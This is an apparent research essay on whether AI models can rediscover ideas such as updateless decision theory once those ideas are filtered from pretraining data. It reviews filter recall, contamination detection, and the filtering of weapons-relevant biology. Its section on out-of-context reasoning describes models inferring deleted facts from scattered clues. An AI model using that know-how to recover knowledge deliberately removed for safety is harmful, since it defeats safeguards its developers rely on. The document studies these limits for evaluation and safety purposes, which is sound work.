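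It is harder to decide whether to remove Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. Dai's opening paragraph mentions it as something Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish soon, and says Dai is combining ideas from the forum's discussions with his own. Yudkowsky said in 2009 that he had no general theory that recommends paying the counterfactual mugger, and LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes the timeless theory's answer as apparently undefined. So timeless decision theory is not the target idea, and its early versions were among Dai's materials. But Yudkowsky's full paper came out in 2010, after Dai's post, and later writers often discuss the two theories together, so testers would have to go through this material passage by passage.

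Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) came out five months before Dai's post. Nesov calculates the value of each policy before the toss and writes that the calculation favors paying, but he points out that you had no chance to commit yourself beforehand and asks whether paying is really an example of winning. So the post ranks policies by prior probabilities in one case but doesn't state the general rule. A commenter comes close to stating it, writing that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y turns up. The puzzle itself can stay in the training data, but that comment should be removed. Nesov's calculation could be kept or removed, but since Dai could read it, removing it would make the model's task harder than Dai's.

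Earlier philosophers had also argued for judging acts by the plans or dispositions behind them. Edward McClennen's resolute choice (1990) allows a rational agent to carry out a plan she has adopted even when she would now benefit from breaking it. David Gauthier's constrained maximisation (1986) favours a disposition to cooperate with similarly disposed people, because those who have it can expect to do better than those who take every advantage. Meacham distinguishes his own theory from both because it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an updateless agent who hears of the game only after the toss has no earlier plan to carry out but still pays.

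McClennen's work can therefore stay in the training data. It is less clear whether Gauthier's can, because a person can have a disposition without ever having made a plan. A note quoted in the *Timeline of decision theory* also describes Dai's idea as following "in the wake of" a 1994 paper by Gauthier about choosing global policies.

Economists had come close as well. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced an absent-minded driver who gets 0 for taking the first exit on a road, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. When he reaches an exit, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose he must either always exit or always drive on. Before he sets off, driving on is the better plan, since it gets him 1 and exiting gets him 0. But when he reaches an exit with that plan, he may think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now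 seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than 1, so he exits. He therefore always takes the first exit and gets 0.

Dai's theory resolves the driver's conflict in favour of the plan. Game theorists also routinely define a strategy as a complete rule for what to do in each situation and calculate its expected value before play begins. Removing every text that does this would remove much of game theory. *Coherent Care* discusses and rejects the view that updateless decision theory merely applies the standard of evidential decision theory to policies instead of acts. If that view is right, the formula was largely available before Dai. Testers instead have to remove the claim that an agent should follow the best policy even when it has already seen that another act would lead to a better outcome.

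The table applies the three rules to this literature. Under the step rule, the thought to remove is that one should judge an act by the plan or disposition it belongs to.

| Text | Statement rule | Influence rule | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, original version | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| McClennen and Gauthier | Keep, with doubts about Gauthier | Keep | Remove |
| Absent-minded driver | Keep | Keep | Remove |
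| Nesov's post | Disputed | Keep | Remove |
| Timeless decision theory | Keep | Disputed | Keep |
| Meacham's cohesive theory | Remove | Keep, if independent | Remove |
| Functional decision theory | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Later essays that Dai's theory prompted but that never state it | Keep | Remove | Keep |

The rules fully agree on only two of the eight rows. The combined rule would remove the last three rows and keep the first three, again with some doubt about Gauthier. Someone would still have to judge individual passages for Nesov's post and timeless decision theory.

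### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem has three parts that testers could target separately: the puzzle, the argument for 1/3 and the argument for 1/2. These usually appear together, so removing just one is harder than the problem's distinctive name and short founding paper make it look. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gives the puzzle and a brief case for each answer on its first page, before Elga begins his own argument for 1/3. Deleting the paper removes all three. Testers who want to keep the puzzle have to edit documents or supply it in the question.

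The definition of the forget-closure gives absurd results here. Elga's derivation, the one from three equally probable wakings, relies on basics such as the 50% chance of heads for a fair coin and the rule that probabilities add up to 1. A model without them could not do elementary probability. The one step particular to this puzzle is his remark that the experimenters could wake Beauty on Monday first and toss the coin afterwards. Testers who use a step rule could remove that remark and leave the rest.

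Removing Elga's argument also means removing much of what his opponents wrote. In 2001, David Lewis replied to Elga, arguing that Beauty's confidence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. Lewis had to set out Elga's reasoning to say where he thought it went wrong, so readers can learn the argument from his reply.

The number 1/3 also predates 2000. In a footnote, Elga says that Robert Stalnaker gave the problem its name after learning of similar examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Piccione and Rubinstein included the problem in their 1997 paper, which also introduced the absent-minded driver, and gave reasons for two answers without choosing between them. Also in 1997, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry analysed a similar problem using a fair lottery, and Elga notes that their method gives 1/3 when applied to Sleeping Beauty. He presents his own argument as different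 because it does not rely on bets. A date cutoff at the end of 1999 would therefore leave both the puzzle and a published method for reaching the answer in the training data.

Removing Elga's argument alone from a modern corpus would not help much either. Other philosophers have since defended 1/3 by considering which bets Beauty should accept or how accurate her beliefs would be on average. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2007) rejects both standard positions and proposes a hybrid. If these discussions stay, the model can recall that 1/3 is a popular answer and construct an argument to fit it. To rule this out, testers must remove every discussion of the puzzle, including those that defend other answers, and then state the puzzle in the question.

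Even then, a model could reach 1/3 just by counting wakings, which takes some care but hardly amounts to a philosophical advance.

A better target might be the lesson Elga draws from the fall in Beauty's confidence between Sunday and Monday. By Monday she has learned nothing new about the world, and the drug has not yet affected her memory. Elga concludes that a rational person's confidence can change simply because her position in time has become relevant to the question. This contradicts Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, according to which someone who is certain how confident she will be tomorrow should already be that confident today, provided she gets no new information and suffers no lapse in reasoning. To work this out from the puzzle alone, a model would have to do considerably more than count wakings, although a follower of Lewis would consider the lesson mistaken.

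Sleeping Beauty and updateless decision theory are not entirely separate targets for removal. The puzzle is the first item in Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), and Dai says in a later comment under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that anthropic reasoning was his original reason for thinking in an updateless direction. Removing the puzzle would therefore remove part of what led him to his theory. Some discussions of the puzzle would also be lost if the theory were removed, because writers have used the puzzle's Monday and Tuesday to explain what being updateless means.

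### Ideas with several discoverers

The idea in Dai's post has no definite date, though the post itself does. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called an email he wrote in March 2006 "a 2006 proto-UDT". In May 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a theory by Joshua von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff proposed planning all your future decisions to maximise your current expected utility, and then sticking to the plan.

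Easwaran illustrates it with a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if he would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead. Under von Korff's rule, the traveller pays the beggar. This is counterfactual mugging, described almost two years before Nesov's post. The rule is also close to Dai's, although von Korff's traveller seems to need to have planned in advance, which makes him resemble McClennen's resolute agent.

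A cutoff at the end of 2008 would leave Easwaran's post in the corpus. To exclude it, testers must move the cutoff to before May 2007 or remove the post separately. Calling von Korff a mere precursor would not solve the problem, because a model trained on text about the beggar and the god would already have been exposed to both the puzzle and the recommended answer.

Independent discovery also makes the influence rule harder to apply. Meacham's 2009 draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* is dated May 20, almost three months before Dai's post, so his project at least did not begin with Dai. Testers can still trace what followed from each discovery, but they have to follow several lines of influence, including one through academic journals and another through internet forums. It is safer to define the idea by what the texts mean than by who influenced whom.

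Some claims of independent discovery deserve caution because people make them after seeing the finished idea. In *Simplificational Causal Decision Theory*, Goertzel (2020) writes that he came to see an earlier theory of his as basically the same as UDT2, a later version of Dai's theory. In Goertzel's earlier theory, the agent imagines a master programmer who will supply it with the program that maximises its utility averaged over possible worlds. The resemblance is real, but easier to notice once someone has written down the rule. Testers should read what each author wrote at the time before counting a theory as another discovery.

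If several people did reach the idea from much the same literature within a few years, that is useful evidence that the test is fair, because the literature contained enough for a capable person to find the idea. A model that fails with the same material and the same puzzle has then done worse than some people did, though success is also a little less impressive. A reader commenting on *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes an informal human trial. He says he had avoided most posts about the theory to see whether he could work out a solution himself, and had been getting close to the same one. He knew that a solution existed and which puzzles it had to handle, which would have helped a great deal.

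Testers could also choose a smaller target, such as Dai's move from choosing single outputs to ranking whole policies. Within his own line of work, that step has one known author and dates from February 2010. Testers could leave his 2009 post in the training data, give the model the problem of the two numbered copies, and ask it to find and fix the flaw in the algorithm. They would still have to remove Meacham's paper and the later explanations of the theory, but they would no longer need to decide whether to remove the work of Gauthier, Nesov or von Korff, because all of it could stay.

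## Can a filter find every text that states the idea?

Nobody can read a whole modern pretraining corpus, so testers who choose filtering need software to find the texts to delete. The software will miss some texts that state the idea (false negatives) and delete some that don't (false positives). Recall is the share of the texts stating the idea that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that state the idea. Testers can raise recall by flagging more texts, but this usually lowers precision, and flagging every text would give perfect recall but leave nothing to train on.

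Much of the evidence about filters comes from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used published research on related subjects, such as virology, as a harmless stand-in for this knowledge.

### From word lists to language-model judges

The filter that needs the least computation looks for particular words. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted biology, then dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus". Their software flagged any document containing at least two of them, or 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents. On labelled test documents, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% or 58%, depending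 on the test set. The precision would be lower on real web text, because the unwanted papers made up over a third of the larger test set and are much rarer on the web.

Filtering out updateless decision theory is harder than filtering on Einstein's name, as Hla did. A word list that included "updateless" and "counterfactual mugging" would catch most of the forum posts. The abbreviation UDT is less useful because programmers also use it for "user-defined type". Requiring two listed terms would keep programming manuals in the training data, but would miss a short comment that names the theory once and then explains it. The list would also miss Meacham's paper on cohesive decision theory, which relies on words that are far too common to list, such as "strategy" and "confidence".

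A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts, can use the whole passage. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents. It gives each document a probability of containing the unwanted biology, and the researchers delete documents that score above a threshold they choose. In the last stage of pretraining, which used higher-quality text, a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of documents and one of 0.5 removed 2.02%. The lower threshold removes more of the unwanted texts but also more harmless ones.

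The classifier depends heavily on its training examples. Nearly all of O'Brien and colleagues' examples of the unwanted biology were scientific papers, and they worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of text. They had a language model rewrite each paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and added web documents that another model had labelled. Testers removing updateless decision theory would have far fewer examples, many from a single forum. Their classifier might learn to recognise the forum's style, and so delete unrelated posts and keep a journal article that states the theory. Rewriting the examples would help only if it changed the puzzles and terminology as well as the style.

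O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reads only the documents that the word list flags. This keeps the whole pipeline under 1% of the computation used in training, but the classifier cannot recover anything the list misses. If the list finds 98% of the target texts and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the combined recall is about 93%. The list would probably miss far more texts if people can state the idea in ordinary words.

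A large language model has the best chance of recognising the idea when it is stated in unfamiliar words. Testers could describe the idea to the model and ask whether a passage makes the same claim in any wording. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Checking the entire corpus with a model as large as the one being trained would therefore add roughly a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A smaller model would need less computation but would be more likely to miss an unfamiliar version of the argument.

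To save money, testers can use an embedding search to choose which passages the judge reads. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts about similar things have similar embeddings. Testers embed known statements of the idea and every passage in the corpus, then send the closest matches to the judge. This can find a statement that uses none of the expected words. But how closely two texts match often depends more on their subjects than on their arguments, so a critic's summary of Newcomb's problem could rank above Meacham's story about Eve. Testers would need to search with many versions of the idea, including some that have little to do with the usual puzzles.

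### How paraphrases get through

Developers of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, have a closely related problem. A model that saw the test questions in training gets an inflated score, so developers search the training data for the questions and delete any copies. They usually look for overlapping text, such as a run of 13 words that also appears in a test question. This works for copies but is very poor at finding paraphrases.

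Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, using the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers published. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts with the same essential content as a test problem in a different form. In one pair, the task in both texts is to write a program that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The two programs do this in different ways and share very little text.

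The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Even so, they found a semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They then tested whether the filters AI developers describe would have removed the duplicates.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
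|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: runs of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: runs of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues found the duplicates by embedding search, then used a language model to judge the matches. Of the matches with similarity scores above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were real duplicates, and the share fell almost to zero at the bottom of the shortlist. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. When one problem was only part of the other, it missed 16.5% of pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces. That weakness matters for philosophy, where an author may state the target idea as one step in a longer argument or as a special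 case of a broader theory.

Exact search also misses near-copies in much larger corpora. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens and accepts similar words in place of identical ones. Its developers list 36 contaminated test questions that only this softer search flagged, and they checked each one by hand. But the tool still compares short runs of words, so it would find a lightly edited definition more easily than a new thought experiment.

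Deleting the original texts and close paraphrases would still leave other ways for the model to learn the idea. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can point towards an answer even after developers have deleted the exact question. Synthetic data is a particular concern because developers now often have language models rewrite web pages to produce more training text. If the rewriting model knows updateless decision theory, it may add a statement of the theory to a page that only hinted at it. Testers therefore have to filter the rewritten pages as well as the source pages.

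An English word list misses translations, although they may do less harm. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes how poorly models transfer facts learned in one language to another. Testers could not rely on this poor transfer for an idea that has been translated many times, so a multilingual judge would be safer.

Finding every source is hard even when the exact words are known. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built CleanSlate, a benchmark for choosing which training texts to use in making a model forget a song or a book. They traced the lyrics of *Never Gonna Give You Up* to at least 147 documents in one corpus, including pages from lyrics sites, a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. Some lines are older than the song they appear in, as when a recent song quotes a poem from 1910.

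Jha and colleagues then used standard search tools to choose texts for unlearning. With texts chosen by one keyword search, the number of passages that models could reproduce fell by an average of 21.4% for works they were supposed to forget and 23.4% for works they were supposed to remember. This partly reflects the unlearning method, since the same texts could produce very different results with another one. Ideas are harder to search for than songs because they have no fixed wording, and Jha and colleagues describe their task as narrower than making a model forget a concept.

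### What filtered models still know

The best evidence that filtering works is the behaviour of models trained on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the biology they had tried to filter out, after removing questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with the strictest filter scored 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, with the score on MMLU, a broad exam, falling from 44.9% to 43.2%.

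The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of it for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted learning it throughout. Models that had learned the biology and then received safety training resisted for less than a tenth as long. This suggests that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover, as a rediscovery test requires.

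The filtered models could still use the biology when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. This is a weakness for weapons safety but encouraging for a rediscovery test, because the models could still understand text on the subject. The result shows no more than that, since the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand. Because the models can use what they read, testers must keep the idea out of the prompt and any search tool.

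Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic report a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured relative to guessing, fell by 33%. According to a summary of the paper, raw accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, the models kept about two thirds of their original advantage over guessing. That reduction may be useful to a safety team, but the models kept far too much of their advantage for a rediscovery test.

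More recent work filters individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge this way and found that it reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would. They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and that it still worked despite labelling errors if the developers used enough compute. The main advantage for philosophy is that testers could remove two paragraphs of a survey of decision theory and keep the other forty pages.

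*DETER* (2026) follows filtering with a second step that uses medical texts to train the model away from predicting such material. This may make up for some texts that the filter misses, although the experiments did not systematically vary the classifier's quality. This second step would be a poor choice for a rediscovery test, because a model trained away from updateless reasoning may fail to propose it for that reason alone.

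These results probably don't carry over to a single abstract argument. Virology has thousands of specialised terms and its texts look different from most other writing, whereas updateless decision theory has only a handful of terms, which its independent discoverers did not use. The biology researchers could also tolerate deleting too much, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did so to reduce false negatives. If testers treat decision theory the same way, they will delete Newcomb's problem and McClennen's work, which they meant to keep in the training data. Anthropic considers it an open problem that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any filtering method to separate cleanly.

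A biology exam averages over hundreds of facts, so a model can remember a few of them and still score close to guessing. In a rediscovery test, those few could include the one idea that matters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge. Updateless decision theory has a precise formula, but the willingness to stick to a plan after it has turned out badly looks more like a tendency.

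Still, a filter with the same miss rate leaves fewer copies of an obscure idea than of a famous one. If it misses 2% of the relevant texts, a fact stated in 50 documents will survive in about one, and an idea stated in 20,000 will survive in 400. The biology filters may have worked partly because many of the facts were already rare.

### How many missed texts are too many?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 5 billion documents and 20,000 of them state the target idea. A filter with 95% recall finds 19,000 and leaves 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents, it deletes about 5 million of them. Its precision is then 19,000 ÷ 5,019,000, so only about 0.4% of the documents it deletes state the idea. Precision is this low despite the small error rate because so few documents in the corpus state the idea.

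Losing 5 million documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, would not matter much if they were a random sample. O'Brien and colleagues removed a far larger share without much harm. But the wrongly removed documents would cluster around the target, in decision theory, game theory and the philosophy of probability. Those subjects might lose much of their literature, leaving the model with less to work from than the original discoverer had.

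Testers could send the 5 million flagged documents to a language-model judge. Suppose it confirms 96% of the real statements and wrongly confirms 5.5% of the rest, the least favourable rates that Spiesberger and colleagues report for clear cases. The testers would then delete about 275,000 documents that don't state the idea, instead of 5 million, but they would miss 1,760 statements instead of 1,000.

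Whether 1,000 missed statements are too many depends on how often a model must see something to learn it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) studies this with biographies inserted into training text. In natural text, models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and they improved mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, which used invented facts and small models with 360 million weights, accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. By either measure, 1,000 missed statements would be enough to teach a model a good deal. To leave no more than eight, the filter would need to catch 99.96% of the statements.

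Other studies suggest that even eight could be too many. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing what models learn from their training data, reports that a model with a billion weights learned some facts that occurred only one to ten times and forgot some that occurred more than a thousand times. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) describes passages that models could reproduce after seeing them once. The models seemed to forget some of these passages but could reproduce them later in training without having seen them again. But the printed examples include a chat bot's help message and a blog's disclaimer, which probably have many near-copies online. The researchers counted a passage as repeated only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with another, so they would have missed looser copies.

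A text can also affect a model before the model has properly learned it. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models on odd statements, including one that linked the colour vermilion with joy. Afterwards, a model was more likely to call sand or polluted water vermilion. Three spaced exposures were enough to produce a measurable effect of this kind. However, each training step used only eight texts. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining steps used about 2,000, so a stray document would have much less influence there.

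A model may also learn the idea unusually well from the texts a filter misses. Filters tend to miss statements in unfamiliar words, so the remaining statements would be varied in wording. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments in which models recalled facts much better after seeing them in several phrasings. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on varied examples of a fact were better at applying it and combining it with others than models trained on repeated copies. That kind of knowledge could be mistaken for rediscovery.

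None of these studies measured how many exposures a model needs to learn an abstract argument. It could need more than for a date of birth, because it has to learn that Meacham's Eve and Nesov's mugger illustrate the same rule. It could also need fewer, because it can infer part of an argument on its own, which it can't do with a stranger's birthday. Either way, an idea that few documents state is a safer target. If only 400 documents state it, a filter with 95% recall leaves 20, which is near the bottom of the range where models start to learn facts.

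Testers will not know the filter's real recall either. They can measure it on statements they have already found, but the filter is most likely to miss the kinds they have never thought of. A random sample of the remaining documents is unlikely to include any, since in the invented example only one in 5 million states the idea. Comparing two different filters works better. Suppose a word list finds 15,000 statements, an embedding search finds 12,000, and 10,000 are in both sets. The word list has then found five sixths of the embedding search's statements. If the two methods make independent mistakes, the word list has also found about five sixths of all the statements, so the total is about 18,000. Together the two methods have found 17,000, so about 1,000 are still missing. But both methods probably miss the most unusual statements, so the true number would be higher. Testers could also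 ask philosophers to write new statements of the idea, then hide these in the corpus and count how many the filter finds.

### One training run per idea?

Filtering requires a new pretraining run for each set of deletions. Each run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that is $31,000 to $47,000. A $476,000 contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. A research group can afford this, but the resulting models are weak and would be unlikely to invent a decision theory. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly 280 times as much computation, or roughly $9 million to $13 million per run at the same prices.

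Searching the corpus also takes a lot of compute, but testers can reuse much of the work. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100s to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, if the 5 billion documents in the invented example are as long on average as O'Brien and colleagues' documents, embedding them would take around 36,000 chip-hours. Testers would embed the corpus only once and could then search it for any number of ideas. A judge that reads the whole corpus could likewise check for fifty ideas in one pass.

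Testers could also remove several ideas from the same corpus, such as a theorem in combinatorics, a route for making a chemical and updateless decision theory, then test one model on all of them. At 5 million false positives per idea, filtering out even ten ideas would wrongly remove only about 1% of the documents. The ideas should come from distant fields, so that removing one does not make another harder to rediscover. Updateless decision theory and the Sleeping Beauty problem would be a bad pair, since Dai has said that anthropic puzzles led him towards his theory.

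Testers could also get a comparison for every idea by training two models. They would choose twenty ideas, remove ten from the first model's corpus and the other ten from the second's, and give both models a problem for each idea. Only one model would have read about any given idea, apart from what the filter missed. If the two did equally well on a problem, either the model trained without that idea had rediscovered it or the filter had failed.

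## Can a model rebuild the idea from texts that never state it?

Even if testers deleted every text that states updateless decision theory, in any wording, a model that produced the theory might not have rediscovered it independently. The corpus would still contain seventeen years of writing by people who knew the theory or had argued with people who did, and some of that writing would be different if Dai had never had the idea. The model might work backwards from this influence to the theory, which would look like rediscovery but would depend indirectly on Dai's work.

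### What traces look like

The simplest traces are words. The name "updateless" reveals half of Dai's theory, so testers have to remove even a passing, unexplained mention of "an updateless agent". The phrase "policy selection" is a subtler hint that what an agent chooses is a policy. But testers can't delete every text that contains the phrase, because engineers who train robots and people who write about governments also use it.

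Replies to an idea are also traces of it. Suppose a philosopher writes that you can't justify handing over money today by saying you would have promised it yesterday, without mentioning who thinks you can. She rejects the theory, but a reader can recover the argument for it from her sentence. A filter can create replies like this by deleting the paragraph of a survey that states the theory and keeping the next one, which lists the objections.

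Other authors build on an idea without restating it. An essay on how AIs might bargain could assume agents that always do what they would have agreed to in advance, then discuss only what happens when two of them meet. The faintest traces are changes of emphasis. A textbook author who knows Dai's work might spend two pages on the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an earlier author would have given it a footnote. The book never states the idea, but it adds to the training data more text about the cases that make the idea attractive.

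Problems that people pose because an idea exists can reveal much more of it. After Dai's post, members of LessWrong discussed a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Say an odd ten-thousandth digit of pi takes the place of tails, and an even one takes the place of heads. Suppose a surviving post describes this and asks only whether an agent that has calculated the digit should still pay. A model could reason from the post as follows:

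1. The word "still" suggests that paying is at least a respectable answer in the version with a coin.
2. Paying looks good there only if the agent judges it as it would have before seeing the coin.
3. The author wonders whether to treat a mathematical fact in the same way. There is probably a general rule, then, that tells agents to judge from an earlier state of knowledge, and the author is unsure how early it should be.
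4. In that earlier state, the agent doesn't know which situation it will face, so it has to judge a plan that covers all of them.

The last two steps together are very nearly updateless decision theory. Reaching that theory takes some skill, but the post already hints that there is a general rule to find, which may be the hardest part to come up with.

If testers delete every argument about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle but keep the story, a detail as small as the time of the coin toss can still reveal part of Elga's argument. In some later retellings, the experimenters toss the coin on Monday evening, after Beauty's first waking. The puzzle works just as well with a Sunday toss, but the Monday toss makes his argument much easier to see. A model trained on this version can infer that if Beauty knew it was Monday, the coin would still be untossed, so she should give heads a probability of 1/2.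 The rest of the argument needs only elementary probability, so the story supplies the only step specific to this puzzle. Testers can move the toss back to Sunday, but only if they realise that the timing matters.

Most traces are much weaker than these two, but there could be many of them. Suppose authors are 1% more likely to use some turn of phrase if someone has found the idea than if nobody has. One such phrase is almost no evidence, but a thousand independent ones would multiply the odds that someone has found the idea by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Real authors copy one another, so their phrases aren't independent, and the calculation assumes the reader has already thought of the idea. Even so, testers can't dismiss traces just because each one is weak.

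### Inference from scattered hints

Researchers have tested whether language models can combine hints of this kind. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, describes the general ability as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the text the model is processing. The reasoning has to happen inside the model, during training or while it computes its answer.

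Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on scattered hints in *Connecting the Dots*. They worried that developers might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough clues for a model to infer it. To test this, they gave five big cities, including Paris, code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a nearby city would have made the location too obvious.

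When the researchers asked the model which city a code name stood for, it gave the right answer 56% of the time. They also asked about the local food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, and it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. The fine-tuning data included nothing about food or countries. The model did much worse when the researchers skipped fine-tuning, put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and had it answer immediately. So it probably worked out the cities during fine-tuning instead of recalling the distances when asked.

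In another task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the results of individual coin tosses, and the models had to infer how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So these models can combine many pieces of weak evidence, at least when all of it concerns one named coin.

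Traces of a philosophical idea would have no such label. The closest task in the study had models predict the outputs of two simple functions, such as subtracting one and multiplying by three. The data switched between the functions at random and named neither. GPT-3.5 identified the right pair more often than chance but performed poorly.

A bigger difference between these tasks and a rediscovery test is that GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. A model that has never read about updateless decision theory has no existing concept to connect the traces to, and must build the theory from its parts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) argues that in many such experiments, fine-tuning in effect pushes the model towards one concept in the same way whatever the input. That would help little if the model did not have the concept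 yet.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic settings, where a few relevant documents are scattered among many irrelevant ones. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far more capable than either. This improvement gives testers some reason to worry, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

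Later experiments have mostly found models drawing conclusions about their own behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* recounts that models fine-tuned to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer with nineteenth-century bird names, and it began to act in general as though it lived then. These conclusions are surprisingly broad for such narrow data, but they too rely on concepts the model already had.

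Such inferences are also unreliable. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which reports experiments on five models, argues that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences, because models link concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* that performance depended on the complexity of the task even for relations as simple as "less than". A model could therefore easily assemble the wrong theory from traces in its training data.

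However, a model taking a rediscovery test could reason in writing for many pages. It could recall scattered objections and puzzles and try to work out what theory they were about. Silent inference from such traces may be rare, but current models are good at this kind of written inference, and testers would at least be able to read it.

### Removing a pattern and training again

In the city experiment, the model had already learned about Paris in pretraining. Linguists have run cleaner experiments by removing a grammatical pattern from a corpus and training models on it from scratch. They distinguish between direct evidence, which contains the pattern, and indirect evidence, from which a learner would have to infer it. This distinction comes from research on how children learn language, and Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical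 Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words. This construction appeared in it 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of utterances. They then tested the models on new examples, counting an item as correct only if the model scored the correct phrase above each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would get 6.25% of items right.

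Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right. Misra and Mahowald then deleted all 2,448 examples their search had found, added more of the other text to keep the amount of training equal, and trained again. The new models still got 47% right. The search might have missed some examples, though it had found 17 of 18 in the final hand-checked set. To test whether missed examples could explain the result, they planted 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order in a corpus without the construction. This made almost no difference to what the models learned.

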